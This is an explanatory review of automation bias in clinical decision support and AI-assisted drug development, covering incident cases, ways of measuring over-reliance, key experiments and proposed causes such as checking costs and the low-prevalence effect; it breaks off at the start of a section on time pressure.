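# Automation bias in clinical decision support and AI-assisted drug development: causes, risks and mitigation

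## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Clinicians receive such suggestions throughout the day as alerts, risk scores and proposed diagnoses, and people who develop and manufacture medicines and monitor their safety now use similar tools. The suggestions are often right, but the bias causes harm when a person accepts a wrong one despite knowing better or being able to find out easily.

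The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, described a clear case of automation bias in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* (2016). An elderly patient was admitted to hospital with new seizures, and the prescriber ordered 300 mg of Dilantin, a brand of the anticonvulsant phenytoin, every evening. A pharmacy staff member typed "dil" to bring up a list of drugs, was interrupted, and then selected diltiazem 300 mg, a drug that lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The ward's automated dispensing cabinet then displayed the wrong drug. Someone had correctly copied the original order by hand onto the ward's medication record, and a nurse had cosigned it. The nurse who went to the cabinet noticed that the record and the screen disagreed, assumed the screen was right, and gave the diltiazem. By the next morning the patient had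 low blood pressure and a slow pulse, and staff caught the mistake.

ISMP got the case from its sister organisation, ISMP Canada, which had found it in the national incident-reporting system and described it in *Understanding Human Over-reliance on Technology* (2016). ISMP attributes two errors in the case to automation bias, the pharmacy's and the nurse's. The pharmacy's is debatable, since picking a neighbouring name after an interruption looks like an ordinary slip, and no machine had recommended diltiazem. The nurse's is much clearer, because the nurse had the correct information, saw that it conflicted with the screen, and followed the screen.

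### Origin in aviation

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots, introduced the term "automation bias" in a 1996 book chapter, when cockpit computers were taking over mental work such as plotting fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised airliners fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They defined the bias by the errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. In another experiment, covered in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 students on a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, recounts that students with the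 unreliable aid made more errors than students without one, and that many followed it even after learning that it could be wrong. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, adds that people with the aid did modestly better on events where it did not fail. The concept later spread to medicine, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now uses it in guidance on medical software.

### Errors, reliance and some neighbouring ideas

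A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as the nurse at the cabinet did. An omission error is failing to act because the automated system gave no prompt. For example, a doctor who relies on prescribing software to flag dangerous drug combinations makes an omission error by prescribing one because no warning appeared.

Omission and commission errors are hard to tell apart when software gives a falsely reassuring answer. Acting on a mistaken sepsis score of "low risk" looks like following advice, but the result is the same as if no alarm had gone off. Goddard classes errors from false-negative advice as omission errors, which is the more useful convention. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating AI-based decision support, likewise has one category for clinicians who treat either a missing alert or a low score as active reassurance.

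Real incidents are often less clear-cut than the diltiazem case. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) describes how Brooke Levitt, a nurse in San Francisco, faced an order for 39 antibiotic pills for a 16-year-old boy. The number seemed high to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode of the first pill, and the system confirmed 39. The boy swallowed them all, had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. Levitt had a doubt rather than a firm judgement, and the scan removed it. A measure that counts only firm first judgements that people later abandon will miss cases like hers.

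Over-reliance is the behaviour that automation bias produces. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) defines it narrowly, in a way that suits experiments, as accepting incorrect AI advice. The opposite fault is dismissing correct advice. The distinction goes back to Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) is one of many clinical papers that still build on it. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. It differs from moderate trust, since a clinician who overrides half of all alerts at random trusts the system moderately but relies on it badly. A clinician who ignores every alert shows no automation bias but may still do more harm than a colleague who follows them all.

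Automation bias is defined as a way of thinking, in which a person uses the machine's output in place of their own search, but nearly all the figures in this field count only the errors that result. ISMP points out that the bias has no consequences as long as the technology is correct. If a doctor accepts everything from a system that is right 95 times in 100, the doctor is equally uncritical in all 100 cases, but only the five wrong ones are counted as errors.

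People can also follow wrong advice without believing it. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, got an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she was sure the algorithm had failed to take the patient's leukaemia into account, but hospital rules required her to follow the protocol. She needed a physician's approval to override it and risked discipline if she did, so she drew the patient's blood. Because she complied without changing her mind, a remedy aimed at her judgement would not help the next patient. A log of accepted alerts would not distinguish this kind of compliance from misplaced belief in the alert.

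Complacency is more closely related to automation bias. ISMP describes it as monitoring a technology less often, or less vigilantly, because one no longer suspects it of error. Researchers mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention and the automated one gets too little. Complacency would be the better word if the nurse had never compared the paper record with the cabinet screen, but the nurse did compare them and deferred to the screen. Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in omission errors, because usually nobody knows whether the person looked. Skitka's comparison in *Automation* helps a little. Her group gave people the same events with and without an aid, and concluded that the extra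 omissions came from having the aid and not from slackness that people would show anyway.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to a piece of information because it was seen first. The information need not come from a machine; it could come from a referral letter or a colleague's remark. Anchoring also tends to pull an estimate partway towards that information, whereas in the classic form of automation bias a person either defers to the machine or does not. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, follow other researchers in treating anchoring on a machine's output as one facet of automation bias. That is reasonable when the clinician sees the AI's number before forming a view. It fits less well when the clinician commits to an estimate before seeing the advice, because anchoring would then mean sticking too closely to the clinician's own number.

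### Where people review a machine's output

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician alerts, risk scores, diagnoses or treatment suggestions about a patient. It includes both simple rules, such as a warning about two interacting drugs, and AI systems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews AI systems that read mammograms, mark polyps during colonoscopy, speed up stroke care, predict sepsis and answer open diagnostic questions. How errors can arise depends on the form of the output.

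| Kind of CDS | What the clinician gets | A commission error | An omission error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing alert | A warning about a dose, an allergy or an interaction | Withholding a safe drug after a false warning | Prescribing a harmful drug because no warning came |
| Image detection | Marks on a mammogram or on live colonoscopy video | Recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark | Passing over a cancer that has no mark |
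| Triage flag | A notice that a scan may show a stroke | Calling out the stroke team for a false flag | Leaving a real stroke in the ordinary queue |
| Risk score | A number for the danger of, say, sepsis | Treating an infection that is not there | Taking a falsely low score as the all-clear |
| Automated reading | An interpretation of a heart tracing, or a cell count | Signing off a wrong reading | Missing an abnormality that the printout lacks |
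| Large language model (LLM) | Written answers, lists of diagnoses, draft plans | Adopting a wrong diagnosis | Never considering a disease that the list lacks |

An LLM is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and writes documents in ordinary language. The table leaves out a few systems that work without a reviewer, because their errors have no reviewer to bias. Sánchez describes one that screened people with diabetes for eye disease with no specialist checking its readings at the point of care.

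In drug development a person reviews AI output at almost every stage:

- In discovery, biologists and chemists choose among disease targets or candidate molecules that a model has ranked.
- Before human trials, toxicologists weigh a model's predictions of harm, and pathologists read animal tissue with software that marks suspect areas.
- During trials, site staff check lists of patients whom software has picked as eligible, and radiologists confirm automated tumour measurements.
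- Around a marketing application, medical writers correct LLM drafts, and the regulator's reviewers may read machine-made summaries of the file.
- In pharmacovigilance, the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines, assessors confirm how software has coded a report and judged its seriousness.
- In manufacturing, quality staff decide what to do with vials or batches that an inspection system has passed or rejected.

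The definitions of automation bias apply easily to these jobs, but the numerical results may not. Researchers developed the measures by studying pilots, students and clinicians, so applying their results to a chemist or a safety assessor means inferring from the similarity of the tasks. Errors can also be harder to measure in these jobs. A radiologist's missed cancer usually comes to light, but if a chemist never makes a promising molecule because a model ranked it low, there is no record that this was a mistake.

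### Counting the judgements that people abandon

The most direct measure needs three facts about each case: what the person thought before seeing the advice, what the advice was, and what the person decided in the end. A negative consultation is a case in which the person's correct first judgement gives way to the machine's wrong one. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the research on the subject, and later experimenters, Rosbach's group among them, took the measure from that review. As a formula:

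negative consultation rate = (cases with first judgement right, advice wrong, final judgement wrong) ÷ (cases in the chosen base)

The choice of base changes the answer greatly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A clinician working alone would be right in 40 of those 50 and wrong in 150 of the other 950. With the AI's help, the clinician corrects 90 of the 150 errors but abandons 12 of the 40 correct judgements.

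| | Cases | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 950 | 800 | 890 |
| AI wrong | 50 | 40 | 28 |
| All | 1,000 | 840 | 918 |

Accuracy rises from 84% to 91.8%, so a hospital would want the tool. But in the 40 cases where the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right, the clinician switched to the AI's wrong answer 12 times. That 30% rate describes how clinicians behave when the AI errs. The same 12 cases are 1.2% of all 1,000, which indicates how much harm reaches patients at this rate of AI error.

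In the table, the clinician with the AI is right in 918 cases, fewer than the 950 the AI would have got right alone. Ideal reliance, in which the clinician accepts the advice whenever it is right and rejects it whenever it is wrong, would give 990 correct answers, because both are wrong in the remaining ten. Of the 72 errors that ideal reliance would avoid, only 12 are over-reliance. In the other 60, the AI was right and the clinician kept a wrong answer. Making clinicians more suspicious of AI advice in general might prevent some of the 12 errors but could easily add to the 60.

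The 30% figure is also more useful for comparing settings. Suppose the same tool is used at a hospital with different patients, where it is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases, and the clinicians behave exactly as before. They would initially be right in 240 of those 300 cases and would abandon their correct judgement in 72. In the other 700 cases, they would start with about 111 errors and correct about 66. The tool would now do slightly more harm than good, although the clinicians are no more biased. The rate over all cases would rise from 1.2% to 7.2% only because the tool is wrong more often.

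Some published rates of automation bias look low because they are divided by all cases, including those where the advice was correct. Goddard asked 26 general practitioners to prescribe for 20 written cases each, first on their own and then with advice that was wrong 30% of the time. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, but the doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of the 520 cases, or about 27. Only 156 cases came with wrong advice. If the doctors were initially right in about half of those, as they were overall, they gave up roughly 27 of 79 correct answers, or about a third. Rosbach's group, who had pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, also divided by all AI-aided cases and got about 7%. These figures don't mean that clinicians resist wrong advice 95% or 93% of the time.

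When the judgement is a number, the researcher must also decide which answers count as correct. Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the level that one kind of genetic test requires. If a sample's true value is 20%, a pathologist who changes an estimate from 24% to 26% has therefore made a negative consultation, but a change from a correct 60% to a badly wrong 90% doesn't count as one because both estimates are above the cut-off.

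### Measuring how far an estimate moves

Weight of advice avoids the cut-off. It is the share of the distance between a first estimate and the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI figure of 70% and settles on 55%, the weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Values can also fall outside this range. For example, a pathologist who moves away from the AI's figure to 34% scores −0.2, and one who overshoots it to 76% scores 1.2. The weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero. When the two are very close, even a small revision can produce a very large value.

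Researchers patch this in different ways, at some cost. Many cut off values below 0 or above 1, which can hide the true size of the effect. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that works with absolute distances:

relative reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This score always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show direction. The pathologist who overshoots to 76% now scores 0.86, almost the same as one who stops short at 66%, and the one who moves away from the advice, to 34%, scores 0.14, as if they had moved slightly towards it. The same group therefore also ran a regression on all cases together to estimate how much the first figure and the AI's figure each contribute to the final one.

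What would a sensible weight be? If the clinician's errors and the machine's are independent and neither leans systematically high or low, the average squared error is smallest when

best weight on advice = (clinician's error variance) ÷ (clinician's error variance + machine's error variance)

The ideal weight on advice is 0.5 when the clinician and the AI are equally good judges. If the clinician is typically off by 15 points and the AI by 10, it is 15² ÷ (15² + 10²), or about 0.69. People commonly give advice too little weight. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which the average was about 0.3, and another study in which general practitioners who judged cancer risk with AI help averaged 0.54. An average of 0.54 is therefore not evidence of automation bias by itself, and may be too low if the system is good. The weight becomes informative when researchers calculate it separately for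 right and wrong advice. A clinician who relies on the AI appropriately would give high weight to right advice and low weight to wrong advice, while one who cannot tell them apart would give both the same weight.

### What a sound experiment compares

An experiment on automation bias has to include cases with wrong advice, because the bias produces errors only in those. It also needs cases with correct advice and cases with none. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) included all three in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients from a list of medicines. Every list contained one drug that was plainly dangerous for that patient. In a third of the scenarios, the software warned about that drug. In another third, it gave no warning about it and a false warning about a safe drug.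 The rest had no decision support. The students could always consult a standard drug reference, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong.

| | No CDS | Correct CDS | Incorrect CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students using faulty software missed 77.8% of dangerous prescriptions, but students with no software (first column) missed 49.1%, many because they did not know enough pharmacology. The faulty CDS therefore accounts for only the difference, 28.7 percentage points. Few students left out the safe drug unprompted, so the false alert accounts for nearly all of the 64.3% error rate. A study without a control group is most misleading about omission errors, because people overlook things even without software.

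The column for correct CDS shows the tool's benefit, a fall in missed dangers from 49.1% to 8.3%. Including correct advice also keeps participants engaged with the tool. If they saw only bad advice, they would soon learn to ignore it, and the experiment would measure their distrust rather than automation bias. If clinicians instead use a good system and the researcher reports only average accuracy, the larger number of errors that the system prevents hides the errors that it causes, as in the 1,000-case example.

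Many studies fall short of this standard. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the literature and found that few studies reported a statistically significant difference from a control condition. Nearly a decade later, Sánchez still graded some of the evidence of harm as only a "signal", a label that covers single studies, and trials that lack the comparison their conclusion requires.

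Researchers must also choose when to collect the first judgement, and each option has a drawback. Goddard's doctors answered, saw the advice and immediately answered again, which makes it easier to attribute each change of mind to the advice. But committing to an answer first may make people more resistant to the advice than they would be in a clinic where the AI's answer is already on the screen. Rosbach's pathologists gave their unaided estimates two weeks before the aided ones, so that they would not remember their first answers. But a pathologist who looks at the same image twice will sometimes give two different answers even without AI, and this variation may explain some apparent negative consultations. Researchers could find out how many by having another group read the images twice without AI.

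## Why do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

Accepting wrong advice can be reasonable. Most suggestions from a good system are right, checking takes time, and a clinician who checked every suggestion would gain little from the system. Some of the errors that experiments count as automation bias therefore result from reasonable decisions to accept advice without checking it. Others come from habits of attention and trust that lead people to skip checks they ought to make.

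### When is a check worth making?

Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss from a missed error, and c the verification cost, meaning the time and effort needed to check whether the output is right. A check prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c

If a check catches 80% of errors (d = 0.8), an uncaught error causes a loss of 100 (L = 100), and doing the check is equivalent to a loss of 3 (c = 3), then whether to check depends on how often the AI is wrong. When it is wrong in 5% of cases, a check prevents an average loss of 4, so checking is worthwhile. When it is wrong in 1% of cases, a check prevents an average loss of only 0.8, so it makes more sense to accept the output. The break-even error rate is 3.75%.

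This leaves out the harm done when a clinician checks a correct output and wrongly rejects it. If that happens in 2% of checks on correct outputs, with a harm of 50 each time, and the error rate is 5%, the average harm per check is 0.95 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.95. This reduces the benefit of checking from 4 to 3.05, barely more than its cost.

The chance of error also varies from case to case. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs, and five of them fall among 50 patients with unusual histories. For those 50, p is 10% and a check is worth 8. For the other 950, p is about 0.5% and a check is worth about 0.4. A sensible clinician would check the 50 and accept the rest, and so would sometimes accept a wrong output without being biased.

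The nurse who gave diltiazem has no such defence. The handwritten record and the screen were both to hand, so checking them required almost no effort, and when two records disagree, the chance that one of them is wrong is no longer small. Reliance is a bias when someone misjudges p, d or L, or skips a check that requires almost no effort.

In medicine, the loss from wrong advice falls mostly on the patient, while the clinician has to make the effort to check it. Suppose the clinician feels only half the loss, through worry or fear of blame. At an error rate of 5%, a check has an expected benefit of 4 units if the patient's full loss is counted, but only 2 units for the clinician. The check takes effort equivalent to 3 units, so the clinician skips it. A course on cognitive bias would not help, because the clinician has not misjudged any probability.

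An employer could try paying people to check the AI's advice consistently. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that the pay needed for this rises sharply as errors become rare. In the simplest case, the employer pays a bonus only for each error caught. The bonus must then be at least c ÷ (p × d) to make checking worthwhile, which is 75 when the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and 375 when it is wrong in 1%.

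There is some evidence that people make less effort when they work with more accurate AI. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which more accurate AI gives people less reason to exert themselves, along with an experiment on recruiters. According to the D3 Institute at Harvard, the recruiters reviewed job applications with an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, or with no AI, and they knew which they had. Those with the 75% system spent more time on each application and outperformed those with the 85% system. Hiring is very different from medicine, though, and few hospitals would knowingly buy a tool that is only 75% accurate.

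The effort of checking doesn't obviously explain the students' errors in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. The students could open the drug reference directly from the alert, and were told always to double-check and to believe the reference if the two disagreed. Most false alerts still misled them. Harder scenarios didn't make the bias worse either. Compared with no software, faulty software raised the share of missed dangers by 33.3 percentage points with three medicines to prescribe and by 26.7 points with eight, although checking eight must take longer. One possible reply, which applies to most experiments in this field, is that students lose little by harming an invented patient, so even an easy check may not have seemed worth the effort.

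### Attention moves away from the raw data

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed the most influential model of how people come to check a machine's output less. In their model, reliable automation, competing tasks and a person's inclination to trust machines together draw attention away from the raw data behind the output (the scan, blood results or handwritten order). The person looks at the data less often or with less thought, and so has an incomplete picture of the case.

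Two feedback loops then affect how closely a person checks the system's advice. Each time the person checks less and no harm follows, they learn that checking less is safe. Parasuraman and Manzey call this learned carelessness. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect and lowers trust. With a good system, the first loop runs hundreds of times for each run of the second. The second loop also weakens when people stop looking at the raw data, because they notice fewer failures.

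Drifting attention is one of the better-tested explanations, at least in simulators where people monitor automated equipment while doing something else. It is less clear whether automation bias requires competing tasks. Lyell and colleagues point out that some experiments have produced it with a single task, contrary to what they describe as the prevailing view, that it occurs only when people do several tasks at once. They suspected that the bias depended on how difficult verification was, but their results did not support this.

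People can also look at the data without taking them in. Lyell and colleagues cite human-factors studies in which some people opened all the information they needed to expose the machine's error but still followed the machine. One explanation is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain sight because one's attention is elsewhere. A doctor who opens a blood result to confirm the AI's diagnosis may register the value that fits and miss the one next to it that doesn't. In the diltiazem case, by contrast, the nurse noticed the conflict and explained it away. A reviewer who sees in a log that a clinician opened the right page can't tell whether the clinician missed a conflict, explained it away or checked the data properly.

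### Trust grows with every correct output

Parasuraman and Riley named trust, mental workload and risk among the main influences on whether people use automation, but warned that large differences between individuals make its use hard to predict. It is reasonable to trust a system more as its record lengthens, but the record has to be surprisingly long to justify skipping checks. Suppose a clinician has carefully checked 60 outputs and all were correct. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time would still have a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, chance of producing that run. To rule out an error rate above the break-even point of 3.75% with the usual 95% confidence, the clinician would need 79 correct outputs in a row. Outputs that the clinician accepted without checking should not count, though they probably feel as if they do.

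An AI's good record on ordinary cases may also be a poor guide to how it handles unusual ones. People can fairly safely assume that a human colleague who handles hard cases well will handle easy ones too. But *Human Learning about AI* (2024) points out that the task features that predict human performance do not necessarily predict an AI's, so people who carry over their expectations of humans will trust it in the wrong places. Physicians seem to find it difficult to judge when to trust AI. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* (Springer Nature Research Communities) reports that the physicians studied could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice.

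People place some trust in advice simply because it comes from an algorithm, even before they have any experience with it. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues gave clinicians written cases of patients with advanced cancer, followed by advice on the prognosis. The clinicians gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician. This can be reasonable, since a validated algorithm may well predict death better than a colleague. But it also means that clinicians may initially give a bad algorithm's advice more weight than it deserves.

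### Why better AI can leave errors that are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. This low-prevalence effect is one of the best-established findings relevant to checking AI, although most of the research studies people searching for tumours and weapons rather than machine errors.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 images in a single session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers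 in ordinary work and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six readers in the session.

The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, because the session was obviously an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have favoured the ordinary work, where the radiologists believed that real patients depended on them. The pattern also matches laboratory results, including an artificial baggage-screening task, cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) says the effect also occurs in airport security officers and drivers, and describes it as stubborn.

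Part of the explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they seldom see, and stop searching for it sooner. That is usually sensible, and it should reduce false alarms. In the mammography study, the false alarm rate was lower in ordinary work (20% against 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem, because rarity makes both reviewers more likely to miss targets. In the labelling experiments of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals in one condition missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items had one. Pooling their answers increased the miss rate, because the majority was usually wrong about the items that had a target.

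The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) publishes international guidance on drug safety. Its *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) warns that high-performing AI systems may need their own monitoring strategies, because people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones. This is a reasonable inference from studies of visual search, but reading a case report for a miscoded symptom is a different task from scanning a mammogram, and the size of the effect may differ.

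A better system's errors are hard to catch partly because they are rare, but also because the system gets the easy cases right, so the errors that remain tend to be difficult for people too. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed this with face recognition. They collected pairs of photographs of different people that commercial algorithms would wrongly match, and sorted them into three groups by the strictest security setting at which the false match would still occur. Then 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs each, three from each group and three true matches. The volunteers caught fewer of the false matches that occurred even at the strictest settings, because the faces were more alike. Rarity cannot explain the result, since everyone saw the same mix of pairs, and neither can deference, since the volunteers did not see the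 algorithm's decisions.

A better AI therefore lowers two terms in the checking inequality: the error rate, p, and the share of errors that checkers catch, d. If checkers catch only 50% of the new system's errors instead of 80%, the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile rises from 3.75% to 6%. So as the AI improves, checking stops being worthwhile sooner than it would if only the error rate fell.

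A more accurate AI can even leave patients worse off. Suppose a hospital replaces an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases with one that is wrong in 2%. Clinicians checked every result from the old system and caught 80% of the errors, so 1% of patients received a wrong result. The new system makes too few errors to justify the effort of checking, so the clinicians stop, and 2% of patients receive a wrong result. If each wrong result counts as a loss of 100 and each check as a loss of 3, the average total loss per case falls from 4 to 2. But the clinicians save 3 by not checking, while the patients' expected loss doubles from 1 to 2.

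### Physicians who did not learn from outcomes

In most experiments, participants never find out whether the advice was right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), they got feedback after every case. Physicians recruited online saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug of unproven effect and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

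| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians analysed | 105 | 118 |
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, "high sensitivity" | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Correct rating of the drug (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

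The 223 physicians generally followed the labels and still believed them at the end. In the second experiment, they also thought a useless drug was moderately effective.

The first experiment shows how a wrong label can produce evidence that seems to support it. On average, the physicians treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would recover, compared with 14 in the second, only because more of the first group got a drug that worked. A physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups to discover that about 70% recovered whatever the label.

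Physicians had less excuse in the second experiment. Recovery did not depend on treatment at all, so the two groups did equally well. The average physician left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. Yet physicians gave the drug an average rating of 47.2 for "low sensitivity" patients. Some may have reported how often treated patients recovered, without considering how many would have recovered untreated. That would explain ratings near 70 for the "high sensitivity" patients, but not why ratings for the "low sensitivity" patients were 20 points lower.

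Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the AI was experimental, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a good defence of the first few decisions, but a weaker one of the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

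It is less certain that the physicians followed the labels because they came from a machine. No comparison group received labels from a human expert. The same team had earlier run the task with members of the public, without explicitly presenting the classification as an AI's, and found the same pattern. The physicians may have been deferring to an official-looking label, regardless of its source. In the first experiment, neither their general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this one was predicted how closely their treatment decisions followed the labels, so a questionnaire about trust may not help a hospital identify over-reliant doctors.

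### Less certain explanations: anchoring, shared responsibility and fluent text

A clinician who anchors on an AI's figure starts from that figure, thinks of reasons it might be right, and stops adjusting once the value seems plausible. Psychologists have demonstrated anchoring many times with other kinds of information, but its role in reliance on clinical AI is harder to isolate. Sánchez describes a pattern of reliance in which the AI's output anchors judgement, but presents it as a conceptual framework, not an observed type of clinician.

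People do move towards advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation published in 2025, physicians prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs and then saw an AI's recommendation. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials. Because they had already committed to a dose, this is not anchoring in the strict sense. Separating anchoring from the ordinary influence of advice requires an experiment in which some clinicians get the advice before they form a view and others get it afterwards.

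Shared responsibility is also a plausible cause, because people often make less effort in a group when they expect others to do the work, and a clinician may treat the software as a colleague who has already looked. In the checking inequality, this reduces the share of the loss that the clinician feels. Sánchez notes that developers, deploying organisations and users share accountability for AI-supported decisions, but this legal and ethical point does not show that clinicians check less as a result. Experiments that made people answerable for their accuracy offer some indirect support for the idea. It remains a conjecture for clinical work, and more so for drug development, where many people may handle a single document.

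The idea that fluent text makes people over-trust LLMs is also mostly conjecture. When a person's writing is clumsy or hesitant, it is often a sign that they don't know the subject. But an LLM can describe an invented drug interaction as smoothly as a real one, so readers who judge accuracy by polish will be misled. CIOMS warns drug-safety staff that fabricated output may be coherent and convincing.

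The available findings are compatible with the idea that fluent writing makes wrong advice more convincing, but they don't test it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Without a comparison using the same errors in badly written drafts, we can't tell how much fluency contributed. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on research suggesting that merely including an explanation can be overly persuasive. Digital Health Insights also describes a study in which medical experts and lay people tended to rate AI-written answers as more complete and accurate than doctors' answers, though the AI-written answers may in fact have been better.

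One small study, however, found that explanations did not significantly change health professionals' trust in a risk tool. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 participants to decide whether to admit invented patients with cancer and COVID-19, first with a risk score alone and then with charts explaining the score. The study used charts rather than prose, and with so few participants it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A direct test of prose would give reviewers the same errors in polished and in awkward text, and would separately vary how certain the wording sounds.

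### Experience and self-confidence

In the 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, and found that operators tended to use the automatic controls when they trusted them more than their own ability to run the plant manually. This suggests that clinicians' reliance on a system depends on how much they trust it relative to themselves, so novices may rely on a mediocre system and experts may reject a good one. Goddard's results with general practitioners fit this fairly well. Doctors with less clinical experience changed their prescriptions more often after seeing advice. Confidence in the original answer and trust in the particular tool also made a difference, but trust in decision support in general did not.

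Experience seems to make clinicians more resistant to advice, but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, doctors diagnosed ear conditions from images and could revise their answers after seeing an AI's. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its answer in 65.8% of cases, senior residents in 84.0% and junior residents in 79.7%. When professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases, against 14 of 30 for senior residents. These numbers are small, and the AI was good enough that accepting its answer was usually the right choice. The professors' resistance might have looked like good judgement if the AI had been less accurate.

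Self-confidence is useful only if it tracks accuracy, and an AI's advice can raise confidence while lowering accuracy. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing what they believed was an AI's opinion. When that opinion was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. A doctor may feel surer after seeing the AI's answer only because the two now agree.

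## Does time pressure make automation bias worse?

Many people argue that because checking an AI's output takes time, clinicians in a hurry will check less and accept more wrong advice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 review, describes considerable concern that clinicians over-rely on decision support when they are rushed or overloaded, and *MDEF-AI* lists time pressure among the primary causes of automation bias. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the effect as firm enough to validate a new measure of reliance, predicting that people given one hour for a coding task will score higher than people given four.

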